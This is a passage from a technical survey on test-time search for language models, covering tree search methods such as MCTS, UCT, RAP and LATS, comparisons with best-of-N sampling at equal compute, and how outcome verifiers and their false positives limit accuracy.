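The search tries heating next if the value estimates are accurate, which corrects the policy, but it puts the mug down cold again if they are wrong, which confirms the policy's error. If the estimates stayed fixed, heating would receive 91 of the first 100 visits in the accurate case and 7 in the wrong one. The exploration term makes the search return to heating occasionally, but these visits help only if they produce new evidence. When a round reaches the end of the task and the simulator reports a failure, backup lowers the inflated value of 0.6, but nothing corrects it if every value comes from the same mistaken value function.

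The policy also limits what search can find. There are too many possible lines of text to list, so the expansion phase usually samples a handful from the policy. If the policy suggests heating 30% of the time, five samples will omit it 17% of the time. An action that the policy suggests only 2% of the time will be omitted about 90% of the time. The value function can't select an action that isn't in the tree. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on the Game of 24, raising the maximum number of candidates per node from 6 to 50 increased the success rate from 41.6% to 74.5%.

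An older selection rule, upper confidence bounds applied to trees (UCT), leaves out the prior:

Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s and w is the exploration weight. UCT applies the UCB approach from bandit problems at every node. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so UCT tries every candidate once before repeating any.

Search methods also differ in how they back up values from branches to the parent node. Wei and colleagues say that averaging is usual for mathematics and taking the maximum is usual for code, where one working program is enough. If the search has visited two branches once each and found values of 0.1 and 0.8, the average is 0.45 and the maximum is 0.8. Taking the maximum reflects the agent's ability to choose the better branch, but a single overestimate can inflate the result.

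### Language models in each part of the search

Besides a policy and a value function, tree search needs a way to predict the next state. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, in which the language model does this as well. The model proposes actions in response to one prompt and predicts the resulting state in response to another, so the search happens entirely in text. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the model describes the new arrangement after each imagined move. In mathematics, an action is a sub-question and the next state includes its answer. The search gives more weight to an answer if the model produces it repeatedly.

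Part of RAP's gain in Blocksworld came from limiting the search to legal moves and using a reward that counted how many of the goal's conditions were met. When the model reasoned without search, it had to produce legal moves by itself.

LATS, from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaces imagined states with real ones. The agent executes each candidate action and reads the result before rating the new state:

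V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is a score from the prompted model, SC(s) is higher when the policy has proposed the same action repeatedly, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The program adds this text to later prompts for both the policy and the value function, so a failure on one branch can influence choices on another.

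On questions that required several Wikipedia lookups, removing the model's score reduced accuracy from 63% to 37%, while removing the reflections reduced it only to 58%. In this experiment, the agent could make up to 50 attempts and received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right. A deployed agent would rarely get such feedback. The programming experiment was more realistic in this respect, because the model wrote its own tests and the reward used in the search was the share of those tests that the code passed.

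The AlphaZero-like system, TS-LLM, replaces the prompted score with a value model trained, like a critic, on the outcomes of the policy's own attempts. On the Game of 24, beam search with the same 7-billion-parameter policy had a success rate of 64.8% with the trained value model and 21.0% with a prompted GPT-3.5 as the value function. A value model also lets MCTS evaluate a leaf without finishing the attempt, which makes deep trees more practical. TS-LLM searched to a depth of 64, compared with at most 10 for Tree of Thoughts and 7 for RAP.

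The benefit of MCTS over moving to the best-rated next state depended on the length of the task. In chess endgames of up to 50 moves, MCTS won 96.9% of games and the simpler method won 67.8%. On grade-school mathematics, MCTS scored 51.9% and the simpler method scored 52.5%.

The table gives some of the original results for all four systems.

| System | Task | Policy | Without search, % | With search, % |
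|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Game of 24 | GPT-4 | 4 | 74 |
| RAP | Blocksworld, six moves | LLaMA-33B | 0 | 42 |
| RAP | Grade-school maths | LLaMA-33B | 29 | 49 |
| LATS | Wikipedia questions | GPT-3.5 | 32 | 63 |
| LATS | WebShop | GPT-3.5 | 28 | 38 |
| LATS | Short Python programs | GPT-4 | 80 | 93 |
| TS-LLM | Grade-school maths | LLaMA2-7B | 41 | 52 |
| TS-LLM | Chess endgames | GPT-2, 125M | 58 | 97 |

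These results are from 2023, on models far weaker than today's. Some tests were also small. The WebShop test had 50 tasks, so the gain there is five tasks. The baselines in the table made a single attempt with much less computation, so the gains do not show that search is the best use of the extra computation.

*TreeFlex* (2026) drops the fixed selection rule and lets the model decide where to search. The model carries out a segment of work from a saved state, reads the result, and then chooses which state to continue from and what to try there. The surrounding program saves the states and checks the model's commands. The model's choices can resemble depth-first, breadth-first or best-first search, and it learns when to use each.

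### What search requires of the environment

Search compares alternatives from the same state, so the agent must be able to return to that state or predict what would happen from it. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that many search methods assume the agent can undo its actions, which it cannot do after sending an email, making a financial trade or administering medication. Li also classifies goal-directed conversations as irreversible.

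Even ordinary web pages are hard to restore to an earlier state. The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already entered, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole site and replayed the actions that led to the chosen state. This works on a benchmark's private copy of a shop, but a real shop's stock can't be reset. Any purchases the agent made while searching would be real orders, and not all of them could be cancelled. The same clicks may also lead to a different page an hour later.

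Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that recognises destructive actions and stops the search from trying them. But some tasks require such an action, such as making a purchase. The agent can then search as far as the checkout page, but it has to decide whether to buy without first seeing the result. *WebOperator* (2025) also separates safe actions from destructive ones, and it tries each return to an earlier page in a parallel browser tab first, so that the main tab is unaffected if the replay goes wrong. This makes backtracking safer, but it cannot undo actions such as sending a message.

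Search is easier in software tasks because a program can save the agent's whole working environment. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves the files after every turn, together with the matching text in the agent's context. To go back, it starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. Saving files is enough only because the system forbids background processes, so nothing important remains in memory between turns. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves running processes too. It copies only what has changed since the last save, which cuts the time to save or restore from hundreds of milliseconds or more to a few milliseconds. Neither system can reverse effects outside the saved environment, such as a payment to another company.

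If the agent can't return to an earlier state, it can search through predicted states instead, as RAP does. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) applies this to websites. In its main example, a language model predicts two steps ahead for each of three candidate actions and scores the results. The agent then executes only the first action of the best sequence. Predicting only a few steps ahead is more reliable because errors compound over predicted steps just as they do over real ones.

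An agent can also score actions before taking any of them. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a one-step lookahead in which the policy samples several actions, a critic estimates Q(s, a) for each, and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one. This method needs an action value because a state value V would have to rate the state after each action, which is unavailable until the agent takes the action or predicts its result. Errors in the critic's estimates become apparent only after the agent has acted.

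## When search beats sampling more attempts, and when it does not

Tree search should be compared with best-of-N sampling that uses the same amount of computation, not just with a single attempt. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes many independent attempts and a verifier chooses the best one.

### How accurate the judge must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared best-of-N with tree search. They used CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, to write SQL database queries and short Python programs for grade-school maths problems. In best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, a judge scored a few finished programs, and the one with the highest score became the answer. In tree search, the model added one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It then completed each partial program several times, and the new step took the highest score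 among those completions.

The first experiment used a simulated judge so that its accuracy could be set. A program worked out the true score s by comparing the result with the correct answer, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when τ was 0.8 or below, and overtook it only when τ reached about 0.9. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because of all the completions. Re-ranking could have used that time for more attempts, so tree search would probably need an even more accurate judge to do better at equal compute.

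Search needs a more accurate judge than re-ranking does because it relies on the judge at every step, not only at the end. Suppose a search must keep the right branch at each of five steps. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time at each step, it gets all five right 33% of the time. At 90%, this rises to 59%. A search that can return to an abandoned branch fails less often, but going back uses part of its compute budget.

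Even with a perfect judge, tree search failed on 25 questions in one set of database questions that the model got right by repeatedly correcting a complete query. In 12 of these, the search had picked the wrong step from several with equal scores. Every step scores 0 until some completion succeeds, so until then the scores can't guide the search.

Real LLM judges were mostly less than 90% accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct one 76% of the time for SQL and 94% for maths. Showing judges the results of running the programs raised their accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on SQL and 8 on maths, but tree search still performed barely better than re-ranking.

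Judges have improved since then, but people now give them harder tasks. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose among eight of its own attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. As it repeated its judgements more times, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. Repetition removes random errors, but it can't help when the model prefers the same wrong attempt every time. The paper estimates that, for two smaller models, such systematic errors make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error that remains as the computation spent on judging grows.

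This makes the 2024 simulation somewhat optimistic, because its judge made only random mistakes. The 90% figure also comes from one weak model on two kinds of task, so it is not a general threshold. A better selector or search could still improve results a lot. Buvanesh and colleagues report that moving from one attempt to pass@5 on the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

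### Comparisons on the same budget

Equal compute is harder to define than it sounds. Wei and colleagues suggest reporting the approximate cost of each problem as

C ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_judge · T_judge + C_verify

where P is a model's number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_verify is the cost of any outside check, such as running tests. If an 8-billion-parameter policy works with a 7-billion-parameter judge and both process the same number of tokens, the judge adds almost 90% to the cost. Many comparisons count only the policy's tokens, which flatters a search that calls the judge at every step.

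*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several kinds of search with best-of-N on 23 sets of maths problems. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and a process reward model of the same size scored its steps.

| Method | Average accuracy, % | Tokens generated, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 | 82 |
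| Most common answer among 8 | 71.4 | 82 |
| Always taking the best of 6 next steps | 71.6 | 56 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 attempts | 71.9 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

MCTS generated 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8 and did no better. With the same number of tokens, best-of-N could have made about 87 attempts. Best-first search did badly partly because it reached an answer on only 53% of problems. The step scores were also less reliable early in a solution, where a search makes its most consequential choices. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier.

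However, the averages don't show that the better method depended on the task. MCTS scored 31.7% on one set of multiple-choice science questions, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. On the two hardest sets, from the AIME competition, MCTS solved 15 of 60 problems and best-of-8 solved 9.

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) found a similar pattern when each method had the same number of output tokens per problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

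| Method | MATH500, hardest level, 10,000 tokens | MATH500, hardest level, 30,000 tokens | AIME, 10,000 tokens | AIME, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 39.3 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 33.3 | 43.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 39.3 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 10.6 |

The budget-guided version multiplies the exploration term by the remaining share of the budget and adds a growing bonus for depth, so it explores widely at first and later concentrates on finishing promising attempts. It did about as well as independent attempts on MATH500 and better on AIME, though its lead on AIME at 30,000 tokens was about three problems out of 60. The budget also excludes the compute used by the 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored every node.

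Both experiments suggest that search is most likely to beat sampling more attempts on problems the policy rarely solves in a single attempt. If many attempts already succeed, reusing a good beginning adds little.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

The most influential negative result comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model. The report describes an attempt to train a model through tree search, as AlphaGo's developers had done. DeepSeek's researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps and used MCTS, guided by a value model, to find answers. They then trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the cycle.

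The researchers name two obstacles to using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The first is the size of the search. In chess, each position allows a limited number of moves, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with its length. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck with solutions that were only locally good. The second obstacle is the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors affect all the solutions that the policy then learns from. They found it hard to train the value model well enough for repeated rounds of search and training to keep producing improvements. They dropped MCTS and trained on the outcomes of complete attempts.

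DeepSeek says that MCTS can improve answers at inference when it has a trained value model, but its researchers could not use search to keep improving the model round after round. They caution that this failure does not show the approach to be impossible, and their account of it contains no measurements. People often cite the failure as evidence against tree search in general, which is a stronger claim than DeepSeek makes.

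### When a larger budget makes search worse

Some researchers have since blamed the search algorithm itself. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran the AlphaZero-like search from the previous section with larger budgets. With Llama2-7B as the policy, more search eventually lowered accuracy.

| Method | Grade-school maths, small budget | Medium | Large | Game of 24, small budget | Medium | Large |
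|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| ReSCALE, the modified search | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

They found that the standard search kept returning to a few actions. Because it ends by choosing the most-visited action, it could select one it had favoured early over a better one it had neglected. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse.

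ReSCALE changes how the search divides its budget at the root:

1. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each candidate action and keeps those with the highest totals. This is a way to draw several different actions at random while still favouring the ones the policy considers likely.
2. It divides the budget into rounds and gives every surviving action an equal share of each round.
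3. After each round, it drops the half with the lower scores, which now include the values found by the search.
4. It takes the last action left.

This elimination procedure is called sequential halving. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it runs three rounds of 8 simulations. Each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third. This prevents an early favourite from using most of the simulations before the other candidates have been adequately tested.

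In tests that removed one component at a time, the score on grade-school maths fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 without the Gumbel noise. The fix seems to work on these tasks, although the Game of 24 decline it corrects was only 1.4 points. It also changes only how the simulation budget is divided, so if the value model scores a wrong step above the right one, sequential halving will still give the wrong step more simulations in every round.

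Ugadiarov and colleagues also ran best-of-32, which scored 53.4% on grade-school maths with 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on the Game of 24 with 2,500. Search did better with a similar or smaller number of tokens. But at the large budget, search used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens on maths, and they did not give best-of-N as many. The experiment therefore shows how to stop search from getting worse, but not whether extra search improves accuracy more than extra attempts would with the same number of tokens.

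### Counting one idea several times

MCTS gives a larger exploration bonus to branches it has visited less. Different branches in a board game are different moves, but in text they may be the same idea in different words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, show a tree in which branches A and B solve a problem by the same substitution, while C uses a different identity. The search has visited A eight times and B and C once each, so it gives B and C the same bonus, although B offers nothing new. They call this count fragmentation.

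They calculate its cost for a bandit problem in which the actions form groups. All the actions in a group have the same average reward. Group c contains m_c actions, and its average reward is Δ_c below that of the best action, which is alone in its group. If every action has its own count, the UCB algorithm's expected regret, or lost reward, after a large number of tries T is approximately

R_separate(T) ≈ 2 ln T · Σ_c m_c / Δ_c

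If the actions in a group share a count, it is approximately

R_shared(T) ≈ 2 ln T · Σ_c 1 / Δ_c

Both sums run over the inferior groups. If each of these groups contains m equivalent actions, the ratio of the two regrets approaches m. This is because UCB needs about 2 ln T / Δ² tries to rule out an inferior action, and each try adds Δ to the regret. With separate counts, it must repeat those tries for every rewording. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for tree search.

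The theorem describes the long run, and a language model's search rarely runs that long. With Δ = 0.5 and a budget of T = 100 tries, the formula gives about 37 tries per inferior action, so eight wordings of one bad idea would take almost 300. The theorem also assumes that only bad ideas come in several wordings and that the algorithm knows which wordings express the same idea.

In practice, nobody supplies these groups, so Zhang and colleagues estimate familiarity from the model's internal activations. They train a small added network to predict a fresh set of random coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, every time an activation pattern occurs. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of the n sets of flips. Its mean square is about 1/n, so a prediction close to zero indicates a familiar pattern. Similar patterns produce similar predictions, so two wordings can share a count.

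Changing only the counts used during inference, while keeping the trained policy fixed, raised average accuracy on five maths competitions from 29.0% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. On questions that required looking up documents, the gains were only about half a point. The search trees for these questions had about 1.8 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.1 in mathematics, so there were fewer duplicates to find.

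The added network is frozen during inference, which weakens the link between the theorem and these gains. Visiting a branch does not make it or its rewordings more familiar. The bonus instead favours steps that were unusual during training, which may well help, but through a different mechanism from sharing counts within one search.

The results also omit a fair baseline, majority voting over independent attempts. The comparison without search uses one sample per answer, while the search rewards branches that lead to the most common final answer, so some of its advantage may come from majority voting. Search did not always beat even a single sample. Before reinforcement learning, it lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 30.5% to 27.4%.

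A cruder way to handle duplicates is to merge them. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) studied SSDP, a Tree-of-Thought method that does this, and DPTS, a method based on MCTS. Both methods had between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem and used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The two methods failed in opposite ways. With 3,000 tokens and the larger model, DPTS produced no answer on 74% of MATH500 problems because it spent its budget exploring before it had finished a solution. With 10,000 tokens, that share fell to 31%. SSDP found answers sooner but used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whatever its budget. When it treated two steps as similar, it permanently discarded the unexplored continuations of one, and it often ran out of branches. With the smaller model on grade-school maths, it ran out on nearly all of the 1,319 problems, and accuracy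 was 24%. Sharing counts between matched steps is safer than merging them in this respect, since a mistaken match only delays a branch.

### Where search has worked best

Search has succeeded most clearly in formal proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an agent inspired by AlphaZero that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that Google DeepMind (2024) reported as the first AI result at silver-medal level.

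In *NanoProof* (2026), an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search, a state is a statement still to prove, and an action is a tactic, a command that transforms the statement. Lean runs each tactic that the policy suggests and returns any statements that remain. If several remain, the search must prove them all. Invalid tactics never enter the tree. The critic predicts how deep the rest of the proof will be, with higher values for shorter proofs.

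Returning to an earlier state is easy too. In *Reap* (2026), every node stores a copy of Lean's state, which the search can restore exactly.

Proof search in Lean still needs a value function. Lean can confirm that a tactic is legal, but a legal tactic may lead nowhere. A bad value estimate in Lean wastes time but can't get a false proof accepted, whereas in ordinary text, a judge that overrates a wrong step can let the error through to the final answer.

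With accurate guidance, search can need far fewer samples than repeated independent attempts, especially on long problems. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics and the policy suggests a right one half the time. An independent attempt gets all ten right about once in 1,024 tries. A search that could recognise a right tactic immediately would need about 20 suggestions in total. Real value functions are far less accurate than this.

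Board games offer similar conditions. The rules determine every next position, and simulating a move takes almost no compute. Ugadiarov and colleagues note that AlphaZero-style systems have reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. The chess endgames in the previous section, where MCTS had its clearest advantage over simpler search, also fit this pattern. Best-of-N is hardly applicable here, because a player facing an opponent can't play eight games and submit the best one.

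The evidence from ordinary mathematics is more mixed. rStar-Math, a system of small models, completed the kind of training cycle that DeepSeek abandoned. According to Cinquin and colleagues, its developers generated solutions using MCTS guided by a process reward model, then trained both the policy and the reward model on them. Wei and colleagues put the typical gains of MCTS in mathematics and programming at 10% to 40%, but the baseline was a single greedy attempt, so sampling several independent attempts might have achieved much of the same improvement.

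These successes apparently don't depend on having a small set of actions. *Aristotle* (2025), a later prover that also combines MCTS with a learned value function, faces a very large space of possible tactics and samples more of them as the search continues. Theorem proving and board games both have an exact check outside the language model, and trying an action and undoing it takes little compute. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend search where a program can reliably verify the final result, and simpler methods such as re-ranking where the judge is weak or the problem is easy.

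### Models that already backtrack

Most of the experiments above used models that write short solutions. Current reasoning models already try an approach, reject it and start again within a single attempt. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an average of 143 such backtracks in DeepSeek-R1's correct maths answers of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, however, wrong answers contained more backtracks than correct ones of similar length.

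Such a model in effect runs its own search, using the text so far as memory. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs these searches from the reasoning of models playing a game. Models with larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. But the high setting lengthens all of the model's reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

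Whether this internal search beats independent attempts depends on the task. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two at a fixed amount of compute. Backtracking did worse than parallel sampling on CountDown, a number puzzle like the Game of 24, but better on Sudoku. The researchers argue that backtracking can hurt performance because training on fixed examples of search can make a model stick to a poor strategy, and because training it to write out every step can discourage reasoning it could do without writing.

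A related choice is whether to generate attempts independently or give the model its earlier attempts before each new one. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that independent attempts work better in mathematics and coding, for models including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. The main reason was that models explored less when given their earlier attempts, and they showed signs of copying patterns from them.

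Buvanesh and colleagues added an outside search to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and measured the total cost in dollars, including judging. The model began up to 128 attempts at a problem. After every 2,048 tokens, it compared the unfinished attempts in random groups of four, repeated this three times with new groups, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. On competitive programming problems, this search beat the better of two other search methods by 10 points. On AIME 2024, where the model already did well in a single attempt, the search only matched a cheaper method that used the model's token probabilities to measure confidence.

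That comparison included only search methods, so it doesn't show whether dropping attempts early is better than finishing them all and choosing among them with the same total compute. Judging each unfinished attempt three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but the model still failed on some problems where at least one of its attempts would have been correct.

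## Scoring finished attempts with an outcome reward model

Best-of-N needs a verifier, but outside formal proof, most tasks have no exact check at inference time. An outcome reward model can serve as the verifier instead.

### Learning from right and wrong attempts

The standard recipe goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The GPT-3 models of the time often made one slip in a grade-school maths problem and never recovered. The researchers, at OpenAI, took 7,500 training problems and proceeded as follows:

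1. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on written solutions.
2. The generator produced 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. A program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
4. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
5. On each test problem, the generator produced 100 new solutions, and the one with the highest verifier score became the answer.

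Step 5 is best-of-N with N = 100. The generator was trained for only two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions less varied, so fewer problems had a correct solution among the 100.

If the verifier gives a solution the probability q of being right, and the label y is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −[ y · log q + (1 − y) · log(1 − q) ]

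For a correct solution, the loss is 0.11 if q is 0.9 and 2.30 if q is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. Cobbe and colleagues trained with squared error instead and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

For many tasks nobody can say that an attempt is simply right or wrong, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. If attempts A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

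P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) )

and the training loss for a pair is −log P(the preferred attempt wins). A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. The resulting scores can rank attempts at one task, but they don't show whether even the best of them is good enough to use.

With enough training problems, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the right answers without learning to recognise good reasoning. A verifier that made a prediction after every token eventually did better than one that predicted only at the end.

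It is less clear how much these verifiers checked the solutions. A large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. The labels also marked a solution as correct if it reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

### Picking the top attempt or taking a vote

Majority voting, the main alternative that needs no verifier, samples N attempts from the policy and selects the most common final answer. As N grows, the result converges to the policy's most likely answer. Suppose the right answer comes up 20% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a large vote is almost always right. But if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, a larger vote is more likely to fail.

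Both situations occur in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a set of competition maths problems on which voting among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%. Voting also needs answers that can be matched automatically, but two correct programs, or two successful sessions on a website, seldom look alike.

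The two methods combine easily. Cobbe and colleagues let only the highest-scoring solutions vote, which worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples and about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting protects against a single wrong solution with an unusually high score, a problem that gets worse as the number of samples grows.

### Exact checkers, scalar models and verifiers that reason

Verifiers differ in how they reach a verdict, and so in the mistakes they make.

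| Verifier | How it judges | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a formal proof | May run out of time on a valid proof |
| Unit tests or answer matching | Runs the program or compares the answer with a stored one | Misses untested cases, or rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Scalar outcome reward model | Reads the attempt once and outputs a number | Rewards features that usually go with right answers |
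| Generative verifier | Writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict | Accepts a persuasive wrong answer |

A checker that never accepts a wrong attempt is especially valuable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that if such a checker rejects a valid proof, the policy can try again. A wrong acceptance can't be corrected this way, because the search stops once an attempt is accepted.

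A generative verifier may be a prompted judge or a model trained for the purpose. Like the generative critics described earlier, it can spend more computation on harder cases, and it can also use tools. *T1* (2025) illustrates the benefit of tools with a toy proof that a verifier that has to recognise correct sums makes no errors if it can pass them to an exact calculator, however little training data it has seen. In most attempts, a tool can check only some parts, and the proof has little bearing on the rest.

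Repeated judgements can't remove the systematic errors described in the previous section, and different judges often share them. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 maths problems were each marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### What false positives cost

Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time. Its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the program submits one of the accepted answers at random. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts about 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 69% of the time. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but about the same share of them are right.

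Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let p be the policy's success rate, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Then a = τp is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. After N independent attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

S(N) = (a / s) · ( 1 − (1 − s)^N )

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the ceiling is a/s. If the policy is right only 1% of the time, the ceiling with the same verifier is 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8%.

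| Attempts | Policy right 20%: at least one right | Policy right 20%: submitted answer right | Policy right 1%: at least one right | Policy right 1%: submitted answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% | 8% | 5% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 63% | 8% |

The last row is discouraging because 100 attempts at the hard task usually include a right answer, but the verifier accepts so many wrong ones that the right one is hard to pick out.

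The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the policy's own odds multiplied by τ/f, which is 9 here. On the hard task, this raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11, or about 8%. A verifier that accepted every right answer would raise this only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.9% would raise it to 50%.

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right. If a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks from the two columns and the program submits the first answer that the verifier accepts, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 51% of the time. An answer accepted on the tenth is right only 27% of the time, because most of the tasks still running by then are hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck accepted answers and found that false positives were more common on problems that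 had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how common they were.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how verifier errors affect code generation, using the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much fuller hidden tests to determine whether programs were correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests failed the hidden ones more often when weaker models had written them. Some models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

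They then penalized every wrong program submitted. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty, and for weak models with a high penalty for wrong programs it could be zero. The mixed example behaves similarly. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, an answer is worth submitting only if it is more likely right than wrong. Answers accepted on the first attempt meet this condition, but those accepted on the second are right 49% of the time, so the program should stop after one attempt.

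Calling the verifier repeatedly and taking a majority vote may not lower the false-positive rate. In an invented example, 15% of wrong answers are persuasive, and each call to the verifier accepts a persuasive one 60% of the time. The verifier always rejects the other wrong answers and accepts right ones 90% of the time. A single call therefore accepts 9% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all the persuasive ones, which raises the false-positive rate to about 15%, while acceptance of right answers rises only from 90% to about 100%. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, drops from 71% to about 63%.

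Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the ceiling whenever they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the 500 maths problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions, so no fixed number of calls suits both.

The practical alternative is to estimate all these rates from a small set of labelled attempts, as Iyengar's method, SPLIT, does. It then chooses the models, the number of attempts and the number of verifier calls for a given budget. Across seven benchmarks, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. One of those rules adapted a 2025 fit for generative verifiers, under which a budget 100 times larger should produce about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many verifications of each.

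### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

The ceiling a/s applies when the program picks at random among accepted answers. Best-of-N instead takes the highest score, so with many attempts the verifier's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy at the very top of its range. Here is an invented verifier for the policy that is right 20% of the time:

| Score | Share of attempts | Right, among attempts with this score |
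|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 5% |
| High | 20% | 80% |
| Very high | 0.5% | 10% |

The verifier is good overall, but it badly overrates a feature that a few attempts have. The chosen answer is right 20% of the time with one attempt, 69% with ten, 52% with a hundred and 10% with a thousand. Accuracy falls in the larger samples because they are more likely to include an attempt with the overrated feature, which always gets the highest score. Such an attempt is rare in a sample of ten and nearly always present in a sample of a thousand.

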